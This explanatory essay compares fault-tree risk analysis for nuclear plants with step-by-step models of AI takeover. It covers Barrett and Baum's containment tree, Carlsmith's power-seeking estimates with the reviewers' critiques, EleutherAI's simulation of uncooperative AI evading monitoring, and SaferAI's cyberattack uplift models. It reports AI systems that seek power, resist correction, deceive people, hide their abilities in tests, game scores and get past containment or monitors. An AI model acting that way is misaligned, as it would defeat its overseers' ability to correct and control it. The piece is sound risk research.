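Estimates for individual systems have generally been good, and most of the serious errors have been in the structure of the trees. Siu and colleagues cite a comparison of predicted and actual reliability for five types of reactor safety system. The predictions were reasonably consistent with the record for four, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Siu and colleagues also note that early analysts, relying on judgement, set the rates of initiating events too high.

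Some risk assessments left out routes to an accident. According to the National Academies, Japanese operators' assessments before Fukushima covered only events that began inside the plant, so their trees had no branch for a tsunami. The assessments also considered one reactor at a time, except for shared systems, so they could not show what would happen if several reactors on a site failed together. In its 1990 study of five American plants, the NRC listed types of failure that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps. The crew at Three Mile Island met a sequence that was not in the 1975 study's trees. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said 40 years after the study that it had missed no important accident sequence, which may be true of broad categories.

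The largest numerical errors came from ignoring shared causes of failure. In 1966 General Electric claimed that one of its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. It reasoned that three systems would have to fail, each would do so only once in 100 years, and the failures were independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. With a beta factor of 10%, meaning that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause shared with the others, the estimate would have been about one in 100 a year.

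Each of Challenger's booster joints had two rubber seals, the second as a backup to the first. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, and the cold stiffened both seals.

Operators' actions caused errors in the estimates in both directions. Operators made things worse at Three Mile Island and prevented a disaster at Browns Ferry, and Rasmussen's team had not properly allowed for either. The National Academies' 2023 report on nuclear risk notes that analysts have since extended the method to include human and management errors. Analysts still have to judge how a crew will behave in an accident it has never trained for.

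The last kind of error is to analyse a system only under the conditions its designers expected. Rasmussen's team considered only reactors running at full power. Challenger's seals had never flown in such cold, and the tsunami at Fukushima was higher than the plant's defences.

All four kinds of error matter most when the calculated probability is very small. The NRC's 1990 study advised caution with any core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 a year. Since December 2013 Japan's regulator has required operators to update their risk assessments every five years, and assessments for the pressurised-water reactors that have restarted now include earthquakes and tsunamis, which earlier ones left out. The core-damage frequencies for these reactors are generally between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year, which is well below those for comparable plants in other countries and within the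 range where the NRC advised caution.

### Useful even when the total is wrong

Lewis and colleagues, the strongest critics of the 1975 study's totals, also wanted the regulator to use the study's method more. They recommended fault trees and event trees for checking existing rules and evaluating new designs, even where there was too little data to estimate a probability reliably.

They could point to a problem with the check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, in the pressurised-water reactor that Rasmussen's team studied. The team found that this problem contributed more than any other to the probability of a core melt. The valves separated the reactor's high-pressure water from low-pressure pipes that led out of the containment building. If the valves failed, the pipes could burst and the reactor could lose its cooling water outside the building. By the time of the 1978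 review, the plants with this design had dealt with the problem. The repair was worth making whether the true chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000.

The team also found that a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, was an important route to a core melt. The regulator issued a rule on blackouts in 1988. After the Browns Ferry fire, which damaged more than 1,600 cables, analysts developed separate risk assessments for fires, and plants now use them to evaluate their fire protection.

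In these examples, the calculation helped by showing which of thousands of possible faults deserved attention first, though a good engineer might have noticed the check valves without calculating anything. People remember the successes, so the examples don't show that the method finds every weak point. A badly wrong total can still do harm if people use it to decide that a plant needs no further protection.

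### What made correction possible

Reactor analysts could correct their mistakes because many plants were similar, so a fault at one could reveal a risk at the others. Operators also recorded failures, which gave analysts better estimates of how often pumps and valves failed, and the precursor programme scored the most serious incidents. A regulator could require changes even when companies did not want to pay for them.

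NASA had only a few Shuttles, and it judged their safety itself. But it did have records of damaged seals, which engineers had found after several flights before Challenger. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

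Even with all three conditions in place, correction was slow. The American rule on station blackouts came 13 years after Rasmussen's team identified the danger. It did not apply in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima, and three of them melted down.

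## Step-by-step estimates of an AI takeover

Analysts have built step-by-step models of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot regain it. Most of the inputs are judgements about AI systems more capable than today's and about how people would respond to them. Reactor analysts could correct their fault trees using records of small failures at plants, but no comparable record exists for an AI takeover.

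### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum, who had worked on the 2013 model of nuclear war by false alarm, applied the fault tree to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017). The top event in their model, ASI-PATH, is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They consider only an AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself repeatedly, starting from a "seed AI" that people have built.

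The top event occurs only if both inputs to the AND gate below it occur. The superintelligence must gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to dominate the world, and it must then act unsafely. Each input requires three conditions, so a catastrophe requires all six.

| Condition | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | A physical limit, or a limit on what people can design |
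| People build a seed AI | Review boards that stop risky projects |
| Containment fails | Limits on self-improvement, confinement, other AIs, or humans with enhanced abilities |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Research into AI safety |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent agents might turn out to be cooperative |
| Nothing deters the AI | A threat it takes seriously, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it would fear none |

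The model has five intervention points, drawn as decision nodes: review boards, encouragement of safety research, human enhancement, confinement of the AI, and enforcement by other AIs. Some could backfire. For example, enhanced humans might keep up with a slowly improving AI, but they might also build an unsafe one.

The tree branches further below the six conditions. A seed AI could have a new design or copy a whole human brain, which would require people to scan the brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation. Unlike the 2018 model of nuclear war, the tree also has "other" branches for kinds of seed AI and failure that Barrett and Baum have not thought of.

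Barrett and Baum left one gate in their fault tree undecided and labeled it "AND/OR?". It covers four kinds of safety measure that people might build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to further training, and anything else. If any one measure can keep the AI safe, all four must fail before it becomes unsafe, so the gate is an AND. If the AI needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe, so the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version a probability. Suppose each measure fails 30% of the time, independently of the others. The AND gate then gives a 0.8% chance that the AI becomes unsafe and the OR gate gives 76%, so the choice of gate matters far more than any likely error in the 30%.

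The gate for containment is also unclear. The AI has to get past limits on its self-improvement and then whatever confines the finished superintelligence. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if either barrier fails, and in the next that both must fail. Their definition of containment supports the second version, because either barrier alone would keep the AI from gaining its advantage. If each barrier independently fails half the time, containment fails 75% of the time under the first version and 25% under the second.

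They put no number on any part of the model. They considered many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought that estimating them properly would need much more research. An analyst who wanted a total would need a probability for each of the six conditions, the effect of each intervention, and the chance that self-improvement happens too fast for people to intervene. Such a fast takeoff would be a shared cause of two failures, because it would make containment harder and leave no time to train the AI towards safer goals. The analyst therefore could not multiply the probabilities of those two failures as if they were independent.

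The top event, a major global catastrophe, is also vague. Barrett and Baum don't define it, except to assume that humanity's loss of control would not by itself count as one.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives numerical estimates. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, and chose 2070 as the end date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. His top event is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures that humanity could realistically reach.

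His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and those plans take into account what gaining power over people would let them do. He worries that, because power would be useful for almost any objective, a system with a flawed objective would try to gain power and resist correction.

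| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Progress in AI may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems may do the work |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training may remove the behaviour, or tests may expose it |
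| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller incidents may lead people to fix the problem first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may regain control |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step, such as a laboratory releasing a dangerous system by accident. He says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood, and that the total ranges from about 1% with low figures for every step to about 40% with high ones.

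In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new figures for the rows, but raising the fifth alone from 40% to 78% would be enough to produce that total. Before the update he had told one reviewer he was thinking of revising that row, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may already be close to losing control.

As in any chain, the importance of each row depends on how far its estimate could plausibly move. On Carlsmith's figures, the third and fifth rows have the most room to rise. Setting either to 100% would raise the overall probability to 12.8%, while setting the first to 100% would raise it to only 7.9%.

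### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report, and 12 reviewers gave an overall probability. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. Half of the reviewers gave 2% or less. The mean was about 17%, mostly because of the three highest estimates.

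Nine of them gave a clear figure for all six rows. The last column below puts their lowest and highest figures into Carlsmith's table, one row at a time.

| Step | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers | Carlsmith's total with those figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 25% to 90% | 2.0% to 7.1% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 1.3% to 5.8% |
| 3. Harder to make safe | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 0.01% to 10% |
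| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 10% to 90% | 0.8% to 7.1% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 0.06% to 12% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 2.7% to 5.3% |

The third row affects the total most, followed by the fifth, but Thorstad gave the lowest figure in both. Without his estimates, the fourth row has the widest range, because an anonymous software engineer thought that early incidents, and the reaction to them, would prevent large ones.

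Reviewers with similar totals often disagreed about the reasons. Ben Garfinkel, at 0.4%, thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, at 0.5%, kept Carlsmith's 40% for the step about how hard such systems are to build, but he expected people to correct most failures. He also thought any systems left uncorrected might have values that were only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones. Research showing that safe systems were hard to build would change Garfinkel's estimate a lot and Aschenbrenner's much less.

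Thorstad's 0.1% reflects his doubt that capable systems would tend to seek power at all. In his review he asked for a stronger argument that they would, a claim philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the claim and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. Even if he is right, the lack of a proof doesn't show that the probability is only 0.1%. Someone who found the arguments weak but not worthless might put 10% in the third row, which would make Carlsmith's total 1.3%.

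The researcher Rohin Shah filled in the rows before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got a similar result. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, and later about 4% after deciding that he had set the fourth row too low. This agreement is some evidence that Carlsmith's numbers are not peculiar to him, but it can't show whether the six rows are the right ones, because both men used them.

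### Which side gets the long chain

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% estimate reflects the division into steps more than the facts. He sees the report as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely. Answers near 50% at every step would give about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

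Carlsmith tried to keep the number of steps from affecting his estimate. His appendix merges the six steps into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. But he had already settled on the six figures and wanted the two versions to agree, so the match is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

He also restated the argument in positive terms, as the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe, and got 95%. Soares replies that this changes nothing, because humanity still survives if any one of the steps fails. A fair test would make survival depend on a chain too. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, and safe AI turns out to be fairly easy to build, and researchers take the problem seriously. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares says these aren't his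 own numbers.)

The example shows how much the framing can do, but it needs a strong assumption of its own: that humanity has no chance at all if even one of the three conditions is missing. If it still had a 40% chance in those cases, the chance of survival would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4 = 53.5%

So both chains can mislead in the same way, by treating as necessary something that people, or machines, could do without.

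Carlsmith answers that some arguments do need many things to be true. To estimate the chance that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, for example, it is right to multiply the probabilities. An analyst has to find the steps an event actually requires and make any hidden cause that links them a separate step. Carlsmith also thinks that he and Soares disagree mainly about the facts. He is somewhat more hopeful than Soares about many separate things, including how fast AI will improve, how hard it is to make safe and how well governments will react, and these differences add up.

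The three-step version supports him on this. Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Total | 5% | 77% | 17 |

Soares also made an estimate using the six steps and got 69%. Changing the number of steps moved his answer by eight percentage points and Carlsmith's by less than one, and their estimates still differ by more than 60 points.

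Soares and Carlsmith argue specifically about the last row, which has the largest ratio. Soares thinks very few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so the world probably won't get a large warning first. If it does, he expects people to waste it. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning, and says he did not expect it to end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but he points to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thinks an AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

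### Distributions instead of single numbers

Another critic, Bates, thinks the usual totals are too high. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay posted under the name Froolow, he replaced the single probability for each step with a range. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's steps, and combined their answers in a simulation. His best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and he concluded that it was more likely than not below 3%. Taken at face value, the same answers gave a risk of roughly 10% to 50%.

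The difference comes from multiplying uncertain numbers. As in the earlier example with 27 combinations, most combinations of plausible inputs give a small risk, because one low input is enough to make the product low.

Changing only the third and fifth rows of Carlsmith's table shows the effect. Suppose that each probability, instead of being 40%, is equally likely to be 5% or 75%, which still averages 40%.

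| Third row | Fifth row | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 75% | 1.2% |
| 75% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 75% | 75% | 18% |

If the two rows are independent, the four cases are equally likely. The median risk is 1.2%, and in three of the four cases the risk is far below 5%. But the mean is still 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's single figures give. Using ranges therefore leaves the overall probability of catastrophe unchanged, but shows that most of it comes from the fourth case.

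A government facing these four cases should still act on the mean and plan for a 5.1% chance of catastrophe, not 1.2%. But Bates is right that the average leaves out information, and he sensibly concludes that finding out whether the risk is high or low may be more useful than refining the total. He particularly wants research on whether people could stop an AI that had already acquired substantial resources. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failing to stop it at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. This accounted for almost all the difference between the two groups' totals.

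The calculation also depends on treating the rows as independent. A single cause could raise several of them. If AI systems turn out to be very good at deception, for instance, they will be harder to make safe and harder to stop. Suppose the third and fifth rows are always both 5% or both 75%. The two middle cases disappear, and the mean rises to

½ × 0.08% + ½ × 18% = 9%

That is nearly twice Carlsmith's original total, although neither row's average has changed. A model that leaves out such shared causes will usually give too low a mean and miss how far the possibilities divide into safe and dangerous worlds. Bates accepts that his results hold only under specific assumptions about the model's structure.

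### The six rows in 2026

The first row of the table depends on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which have always varied widely. The reviewers' estimates of the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 ranged from 10% (the philosopher David Wallace) to more than 99% (an anonymous computer scientist). Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. Ten of the 42 people in Bates's survey expected advanced AI in 2070 or later. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, expected superintelligence within three decades, and perhaps much sooner, unless a disaster or a major effort slowed it down.

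The probability in the first row should be higher now than in 2021. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his industry's models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and superhuman skill at some tasks doesn't show that a system plans well over long periods. But even if APS systems were certain to exist by 2070, Carlsmith's total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

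An early date affects the total more through the later rows than through its own. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if such systems arrived after 2070, because researchers would have more time to learn how to make them safe. If early arrival is certain and also raises the third row from 40% to 60%, the total becomes 12%. An analyst who changes only the date will miss the effect on the later rows.

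The pressure that Carlsmith predicted in the second row is easy to see. Axios reports that investors are pressing AI companies to build quickly, and that stock market listings and Chinese competitors add to the pressure. Companies are also building agents that act without step-by-step instructions. His 80% now looks somewhat low, although specialised systems could still do much of the work.

The evidence on the third row is mixed. Researchers regularly report AI systems that deceive people, hide their abilities in tests or find ways to score well without doing the task. These reports make it harder to argue that unwanted behaviour will never appear. However, the row is about how hard it is to build a safe system compared with an unsafe one that people would still want to use. Tests that catch bad behaviour before release are evidence against the row's claim, and a count of bad incidents doesn't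 include the behaviour that tests miss.

Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. These are precursors of the event in the fourth row, though they fall far short of its trillion dollars of damage. The probability in that row should fall if companies and governments treat the incidents as the warnings Carlsmith hoped for and fix the underlying problems, but it should rise if they fix only the particular faults and carry on.

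For the fifth row, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. This is reassuring about this year but provides little evidence about 2070, because the row concerns systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. No experiment provides evidence about the sixth row, which is mostly a moral judgement. People can treat it very differently. Barrett and Baum, for example, assume that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe.

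Overall, the evidence supports raising the probabilities in the first two rows, which had the least room to rise apart from the sixth. The third, fourth and fifth still depend heavily on judgement, and the reviewers disagreed most about them.

### A race instead of a chain

A chain of six steps cannot show AI systems and their overseers reacting to each other over many years. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a web page by the research group EleutherAI, describes a simulation meant to show this. It divides the work done by AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. People and cooperative AI produce more cooperative AI, but they also produce some uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. They develop monitoring that finds and fixes bad behaviour, while uncooperative AI spreads by itself and gets better at evading the monitoring.

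Whether uncooperative AI can spread without human help makes a large difference. If it does 1% of the work now and its ratio to cooperative AI doubles every year, it will do more than half of the work within seven years. If the ratio halves every year instead, only leakage keeps uncooperative AI from disappearing. EleutherAI thinks that almost all uncooperative behaviour today comes from leakage, and calls the possible change to self-propagation the most important thing to understand.

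With the best-guess inputs, about 25% of AI work ends up uncooperative, and small changes in the inputs lead to a full takeover. The 25% is a share of the work, not the probability of a takeover, so it isn't comparable to Carlsmith's 5%. EleutherAI also ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the uncertain inputs. The uncooperative share stays low forever in some of the simulated futures and keeps rising in others.

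The simulation handles feedback that a fault tree or a standard Bayesian network would have to leave out. But its central result lies close to a tipping point, so a modest error in one input could change the predicted outcome from safety to takeover, or the reverse. EleutherAI proposes checking an important input by keeping old AI models and retesting them with newer tools. If the new tests find much more bad behaviour in the same models, the original tests missed a lot. If repeated tests stop finding more, researchers have probably found most of it. Like the precursor programme for reactors, this gives analysts something to measure before any catastrophe happens.

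Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds? Risk and uncertainty about AI existential risk*, criticises another recent model, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity is doomed only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that someone with no opinion about the layers should estimate a higher probability of doom than the model first suggests, because of how the layers relate to one another. He also separates risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. His criticism also applies to Carlsmith's table, because a 50% that reflects ignorance is multiplied in the same way as a 50% based on known odds, such as those of a fair coin.

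### Whether the numbers are only guesses

People in the field call their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios lists figures ranging from 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20%, then said that anyone who estimates the probability is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, also thinks any figure is a wild guess, though he considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one.

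Hinton's description fits the totals, and Carlsmith would probably not object, since he asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". The total is still a guess after it is split into six estimates, but the split lets other people see which estimate they disagree with, as Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner could. A p(doom) of 0.5% alone would not have shown them that.

Nielsen finds the phrase "probability of doom" badly misleading because the outcome depends on what people choose to do, and he has heard employees of AI companies use it as if they had no say. This is a good reason not to quote a total probability by itself, but it is a weaker objection to a tree, which can include those choices. ASI-PATH has decision nodes for this purpose, and an analyst could fill in Carlsmith's fourth and fifth rows separately for a world with strict rules on AI and a world without them.

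He also explains why better evidence is hard to get. A convincing description of how an AI could destroy humanity might help someone do it, so careful people keep the details vague, and critics then dismiss the argument as vague. A convincing argument would also lead people to act, which could prevent the catastrophe and make the forecast look wrong. Any route that a human can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence, so no analyst can list the routes that only a superintelligence would find. This last problem is the most serious for a fault tree, because those routes belong in the "other" branch, where there are no failures to count.

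Some researchers have looked for questions that can be answered sooner. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

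## Risk models built for AI developers and regulators

Regulators can't wait until 2030 for answers to such questions, because developers keep releasing more capable AI systems. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, agree to model and estimate "systemic" risks. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Companies are supposed to use "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code does not define them, and specialists don't agree on what they are. The Code's risk-modelling section, Measure 3.3, applies to providers of the most advanced models, who have extra duties under Article 55 of the Act.

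California's law SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. It covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That definition is close to a usable top event for a fault tree, but this law, too, leaves the assessment method largely unspecified.

Developers mostly measure what their models can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test each model against them and add safeguards when it crosses one. Because these thresholds measure only capabilities, they don't show how much harm to expect or whether the safeguards are enough. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by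 evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Murray and colleagues want risk models to supply some of that evidence.

They also want limits on the risk itself, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

### SaferAI's six steps

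Murray and his colleagues work at the research group SaferAI. (One of them, Steve Barrett, should not be confused with Anthony Barrett, who modelled nuclear war by false alarm. Anthony Barrett's co-author Seth Baum was among the paper's advisers and reviewers.) Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
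3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no significant help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose tests of AI systems, usually benchmarks, that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could pass harder and harder tests. *Uplift* is the increase due to AI.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

For deliberate attacks, four factors give the expected damage per year:

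number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Modest increases in each factor can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. If AI raised all four factors by 20%, expected damage would slightly more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A company that measured only the success rate of attacks would see a 20% increase.

SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Its researchers think it would also work for the Code's other systemic risks, but for loss of control over AI there is no baseline without AI, so the third step would have to change. Luca Righetti has made a related estimate of how much the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

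### From benchmark scores to risk

In the cyber application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build nine models, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They started from lists of attackers, targets and methods that allow 560 combinations, and left out unrealistic scenarios, near-duplicates and those in which they expected AI to make little difference.

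They used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real security flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. For each factor, the experts looked at five tasks from one benchmark, in order of difficulty. They assumed each task in turn was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, and estimated the factor for attackers who had that AI. An analyst can then use a new AI system's benchmark scores to estimate its risk without asking the experts again.

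The link between a task and a factor can be weak. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI can deceive people, although phishing depends on deception. Jackson and colleagues add that most evaluations use controlled, simplified conditions, while real attackers face defenders who respond. The experts have to use their judgement to account for these differences, so a precise benchmark score can still lead to a very uncertain estimate of risk.

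### A model of ransomware

One of the nine models covers ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In the model, criminal groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The groups also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it. The table gives the baseline estimates for the number of groups and attempts, along with three steps from the methodology paper's example of a similar attack.

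| Baseline input | Low (5%) | Most likely | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| The group runs its software on the firm's computers | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| It gains an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| It collects the files it wants | 75% | 90% | 95% |

The most likely values imply about 2,000 attempts a year. About 32% of attempts would pass the three steps shown (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9), and the other steps would lower that further.

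To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware, and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of these groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of those break in by the method in the scenario. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Their sources disagreed about how many groups both lock and steal data, and they chose 40% because it was the easiest figure to use. At 80%, there would be about 19 groups, and the expected damage would double.

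The estimate of the number of attempts is harder to defend. The modelers calculated from staff time that a group could realistically make at most about 150 attempts a year, but past records suggested about 350. They chose 200 as the most likely value, which is above their own ceiling. Since 150 can't be the maximum if groups really make 350 attempts, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the compromise between them may be wrong too.

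Errors like these affect the estimate of total damage more than the estimate of uplift. If the true number of groups is twice the estimate both with and without AI, the estimated total is wrong by a factor of two, but the ratio between the two cases is correct. This is a good reason to report uplift as a ratio.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They altered three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three changes, which they took as evidence that the review process works, but they had warned him that some values might be false. They had also raised the probability of the first step in the table from 50% to 85%, and he said only that the new range was probably "a little high". He suggested 60%, so he may have anchored on the false value even though he noticed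 the error.

### What the experts expected

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached agreed to estimate the uplift for this ransomware model. Each had to give about 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, then discuss them with the others and revise them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of its difficulty.

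The experts expected AI to raise the total damage considerably, and more so as the AI improved. SaferAI also ran the risk model with estimates from language models instead of the experts. The language models' estimates also showed an increase, but the increase from the experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large. The two sets of probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the language models' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower.

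That matters for the other eight scenarios, where only language models estimated the uplift. A cybersecurity expert checked their answers for implausible values, but answers that each look plausible can still give a total that is far too low.

### Results from nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. An AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks raised it further. The researchers had already excluded scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers little help, so these results don't show that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack.

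None of the four factors was the main source of uplift in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source. The models also showed little sign that ransomware groups would use AI to move from small firms to large ones, since the number of groups attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms hardly changed.

The largest increase at the October 2025 level was in the fraud scenario, where an amateur uses phishing emails to redirect a payment. The explanation generated by the language models was that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. That may well be true, but neither benchmark measures those abilities, so this result depends little on the test scores on which the method relies.

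In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to lower the risk. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the language models' estimates allowed for the possibility that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The second is that the models gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the middle value stays the same. Suppose the baseline number of attacks is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, with an average of 37. If the estimate with AI is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20, the average is about 12. The risk seems to fall by two-thirds, even though the middle value is still 10. The same effect could be hiding some of the uplift in the scenarios where the total rose.

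Two other assumptions have the opposite effect and raise the estimated risk. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Suppose the damage is 100 without AI and 300 with it. If safeguards stop half the attackers from using the AI, and the two halves are otherwise alike, the damage is 200. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because people can still get around them, even in the most advanced AI models, but they expect to have to account for safeguards as these improve.

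The results are also becoming outdated. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of them in 2025. At that pace, the estimates for an AI that solves every task probably describe the present better than those for October 2025. Once systems can solve every task, the benchmarks can't be used to distinguish between them, and the experts have to make new estimates using harder tasks.

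The simulation also leaves out how much damage varies from year to year. It produces a range for the average yearly damage, which reflects only the experts' uncertainty about that average. Suppose they knew for certain that a type of attack causes $10 billion of damage once a century and none otherwise. The average would be $100 million a year with no uncertainty, so the simulation would show no chance of damage exceeding $1 billion in a year, when the actual chance would be about 1%. Murray and colleagues want to support claims about the probability that damage will exceed a given amount. That would require modeling rare, very large losses separately, as they recommend.

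SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and think the risk models are more useful for comparing risks and deciding what to investigate first. But comparisons between scenarios can also mislead if the language models' ranges distorted some results more than others.

### Bands and thresholds

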